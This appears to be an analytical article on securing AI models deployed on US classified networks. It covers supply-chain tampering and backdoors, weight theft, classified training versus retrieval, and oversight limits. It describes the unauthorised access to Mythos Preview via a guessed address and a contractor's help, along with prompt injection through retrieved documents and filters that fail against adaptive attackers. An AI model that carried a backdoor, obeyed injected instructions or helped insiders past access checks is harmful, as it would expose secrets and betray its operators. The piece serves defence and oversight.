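The intelligence agencies have disclosed less than the Pentagon. In May the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos despite the administration's attempt to ban the company. OpenAI's agreement excludes the NSA unless the two sides sign a new one. Outsiders do not know which model versions most agencies use or how many people can use them.

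Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. The migration supports this view, because a supplier the Pentagon wanted to remove in February was still doing some of its classified work in September. Using several suppliers makes it less likely that one dispute or outage will leave users without AI.

However, each supplier also adds another route for tampering. If each had an independent 2% chance a year of delivering a compromised product, the chance of receiving at least one in a year would be about 15% with eight suppliers. A compromised model would affect fewer users if the work were spread across several models. Staff could also compare its answers with another model's, but only if someone were assigned to do so.

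### From the developer to the analyst

OpenAI has published the most about how a model gets onto a classified network and who controls it there. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promised to supply its models only through the cloud, to run its own "safety stack" (the filters and other safeguards around the model), and to provide security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. The agreement covers hosting, support and updates, and the rest of the path below is inferred from how developers train models and how classified networks take in files.

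| Step | Who could read the model or its data | Who could alter the model or its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's staff and some of its suppliers | The same people, plus strangers who plant material in the training data |
| Transfer | Staff who package, inspect and carry the files | The same people |
| Hosting | Cleared cloud administrators | Those administrators, and OpenAI through its filters |
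| Use | Analysts see the answers; software contractors may also see questions and documents | Anyone who writes a document that the model reads |
| Updates | Cleared engineers who install the new files | OpenAI, and anyone who tampers with an update before it arrives |

The developer trains the model before the government has any control over it. Thousands of people without a clearance may work for the developer and its suppliers, although only some of them can access the weights. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit one of them than a cleared administrator on the classified network.

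Staff move the model by copying its weights and the software that runs them onto the classified network, using a drive or cross-domain equipment. They can use a digital signature to detect changes made on the way. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key, and the agency recomputes the fingerprint on arrival. If anyone changed even one weight in transit, the fingerprints will not match. But a valid signature shows only that the files are the ones the developer sent, because a developer could unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

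Once the model is installed, OpenAI's filters have to scan questions and answers to check them. OpenAI says this will let it verify independently that the Pentagon respects the limits in the contract. To do so, its cleared staff probably need to see at least some of what users ask, or reports derived from it. This gives an outside company a way to notice misuse, but it also increases the number of people who can learn what analysts are working on.

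It is unclear who has the final say over updates. OpenAI said in February that it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack and would update the filters itself, but the White House memorandum of June requires the government's approval for material changes. Both could hold if officials review each update before installation, as they should on an isolated network. However, Microsoft's digital escorts showed that such a review offers little protection when the reviewer cannot understand the change.

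### The copy that stays outside

After the transfer, the developer still has its own copy of the model. Commercial customers usually use the same weights or closely related ones, as do many soldiers and civil servants doing unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, on 31 August, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had tested the OpenAI product's security for months before approving it for unclassified work.

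An attacker who wants the weights can therefore ignore the classified network. As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 1% chance a year of stealing the classified copy and, independently, a 20% chance of stealing the developer's copy. The chance of losing at least one is 20.8%. If the agency made its own copy impossible to steal, the chance would still be 20%. The agency could reduce the risk further only by helping the developer protect its copy, or by using a model that the developer sells to nobody else and then deletes from its own systems.

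A recent intrusion at Anthropic shows that the commercial side of AI has weak points, but also that access to a company's network does not necessarily give access to its models. Researchers at the security company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that they reached salary details and staff messages, but Anthropic said they did not reach source code or model weights.

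Theft of the weights hardly matters for some of the Pentagon's new suppliers. Michael said that the May agreements included open-source models, and the German broadcaster DW describes Reflection as a startup that makes them. A foreign intelligence service can download and study an open model, but the agency using it can also do so, and can scan the weights for backdoors without anyone's permission. An agency that already assumes the enemy has the model may consider this a good trade-off.

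The agency's additions, including the analysts' questions, their documents and any extra training, stay on the classified network and may be worth more to a spy than the model itself.

### Training on classified data

Training a model on classified data makes it different from the commercial version, and the differences are secret. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on such data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train copies of their models in a secure data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases.

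Such a model might give better answers about past operations or foreign equipment that public sources do not cover. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had built a similar language model from a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether anyone had put it into use.

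Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the main danger was exposure of the data within the department, rather than to the public. If the whole department used one model, an employee might learn from it what only another was cleared to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems, gave German the example of an analyst of Iraq who asks an AI assistant for the real names of agents in Asia. A conventional database would check the analyst's permissions and refuse to open the file, but training a model on the file mixes its contents into the same weights that hold everything else, so there is no separate file to block.

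The developer could train the model to refuse such questions, or put a filter in front of it. But these defences often fail against attackers who adapt, and a cleared insider could be one. A filter would also have to recognise a secret that the model had paraphrased, translated or worked out from several documents.

A stricter rule would let people use the model only if they are cleared for everything in its training data. This quickly becomes impractical as compartments are added. Suppose an agency trains a model on five compartments, each open to half of its analysts, and access to one is independent of access to the others. Only one analyst in 32 could use the model. Training a separate model for each combination of compartments would require 31 models.

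Most current systems avoid the problem by looking documents up instead of training on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. As German describes it, the agency keeps its documents in separate libraries indexed by meaning. When an analyst asks about warships in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only the libraries that this analyst may use and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages. Many of these systems then delete the exchange, so the secret never becomes part of the model's weights.

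Retrieval is safer mainly because ordinary software checks permissions before the model receives any documents. An auditor can read that software and test whether the Iraq analyst gets a document about China. Nobody can check as reliably what a trained model has learned.

Some risks remain. Permissions are often too broad, as Chelsea Manning's were, and an insider could find damaging material much faster with a good search assistant than by browsing. A retrieved document may contain hidden instructions to the model. Deleting exchanges leaves less to steal, but it may also destroy evidence that would expose an insider, so an agency probably needs protected logs even if the model retains nothing.

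Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice a "Catch-22" because a model given enough information to do its job would hold too many secrets. Retrieval seems better for most questions about particular facts. Training may be worth the risk for a narrow skill that requires examples more than facts, such as recognising a type of ship in radar images, especially if everyone who uses the model already has access to those images.

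### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was restricted but not classified. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published the report two weeks later.

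The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model had help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named the addresses of its other models (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, 2026). Hackers had earlier taken information about these naming conventions from Mercor, an AI training company, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

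Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had accessed Mythos through a contractor's environment, and that it had found no sign the access went further. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly used the model. Members reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not attack anyone. They could query the model, but there is no evidence that they copied its weights.

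The hidden address was a small case of security through obscurity. It followed a pattern, so anyone who knew the pattern could guess it. The group's guess would have done no harm if the server had then checked that each visitor was authorised to use that particular model. The contractor's existing access seems to have satisfied whatever check there was.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people in the chosen companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". His claim that China must therefore have had access is a guess. But the case does suggest that people share access more readily than they expose scandals. If 5,000 people had access, the lowest leak rate in David Grimes's model would imply less than a 0.1% chance of exposure in two weeks. One incident cannot establish a new rate, particularly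 when it drew attention because there was a leak, but Grimes's figure looks like a poor guide to this kind of leak.

Air gaps and vetting are real advantages, and much of this could not happen in the same way on a classified network. A stranger who guessed an internal address would have no connection to reach it. A cleared contractor could not easily let friends on the internet try the model, and would risk prison for doing so.

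The contractor's own misuse would be easier to repeat on a classified network. Someone with a legitimate Top Secret account could guess the address of a model reserved for another compartment, since agencies also name their servers by pattern. Only a permission check on every request would stop them. Agencies also rely on contractors for the cloud, the software and increasingly the models, so a weakness at any of these companies may expose a system that the agency itself guards well.

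Unauthorized access may also be hard to detect on classified networks. Anthropic's statement that it was "investigating a report" suggests that it learned of the access from journalists. Unlike a foreign spy, the forum members were willing to talk to the press.

### Who can check

Someone other than the users and suppliers must be able to discover such failures. *The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues that classified AI makes this unusually hard. National security work is a black box to the public, and often to Congress and the courts. AI is a second black box because even its developers cannot fully explain how a model reaches a particular answer. When agencies use AI in secret, each kind of opacity makes the other harder to overcome.

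An overseer would normally ask the responsible official to explain a decision. An official who relied on a model may not know the real explanation, and the outside researchers best able to investigate the model lack the clearance to see what happened. Deeks was concerned less with computer security than with whether agencies act lawfully and competently and can justify their decisions. But a poisoned model and one that is wrong by accident can produce the same bad answer, and an overseer needs much the same access to detect either problem.

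One of her proposals was to regulate high-risk uses of AI somewhat as the law regulates covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. She did not conclude that agencies should stop using AI or publish how it works.

Inspectors general with security clearances already oversee secret systems. They can demand classified documents and visit classified sites, and the Pentagon's inspector general found the unlocked server racks at missile-defence facilities. But a backdoor in a model is harder to recognise than an unlocked rack. The independence of inspectors general has also come into question since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

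Congressional committees can obtain secrets too. The public knows about the Mythos test of classified systems because a senator on the intelligence committee chose to mention it. But committees depend heavily on what agencies tell them, and few of their members or staff are AI specialists. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August while the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Secret measures may well be sensible, but outside experts cannot point out gaps in them.

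Testing inside the government is the most direct check on a model. The NSA has a key role in a new programme for this testing, but participation is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Testers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to security, as parts of the NSA did with Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

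Journalists have had trouble establishing even what the contracts require. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reported that prototypes ordered in July 2025 had become the basis for the tools on classified networks. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, reflected a classified deployment.

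Another document contained a request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this clause came from a draft it had rejected. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Outsiders could not tell from the released papers whether OpenAI was right. The answer has some bearing on security, because a model that rarely refuses its users may also be more likely to help an insider attack the network it runs on.

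OpenAI's cleared researchers are another possible check, since they understand the model and do not answer to the Pentagon. The company says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But it would lose the revenue, and Anthropic's experience shows that a supplier that insists on limits risks more than revenue.

Official guidance on securing these systems is sensible but limited. In April 2024 the NSA and partner agencies in the United States and abroad published advice for organisations that run AI built by others, including the owners of national security systems. It recommends verifying signatures, tightly restricting access to the weights, and retesting a model after every change. It also advises staff to inspect an imported model in a separate secure area before use, with specialised scanners where available. Further guidance in May 2025 on training data recommended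 recording where each item came from and using signatures to detect later changes.

An agency that followed all of this would close many of the gaps along the model's path, particularly during transfer and updates. It would still depend on the developer's account of how it trained the model, and on scanners that can find some backdoors but cannot rule out others.
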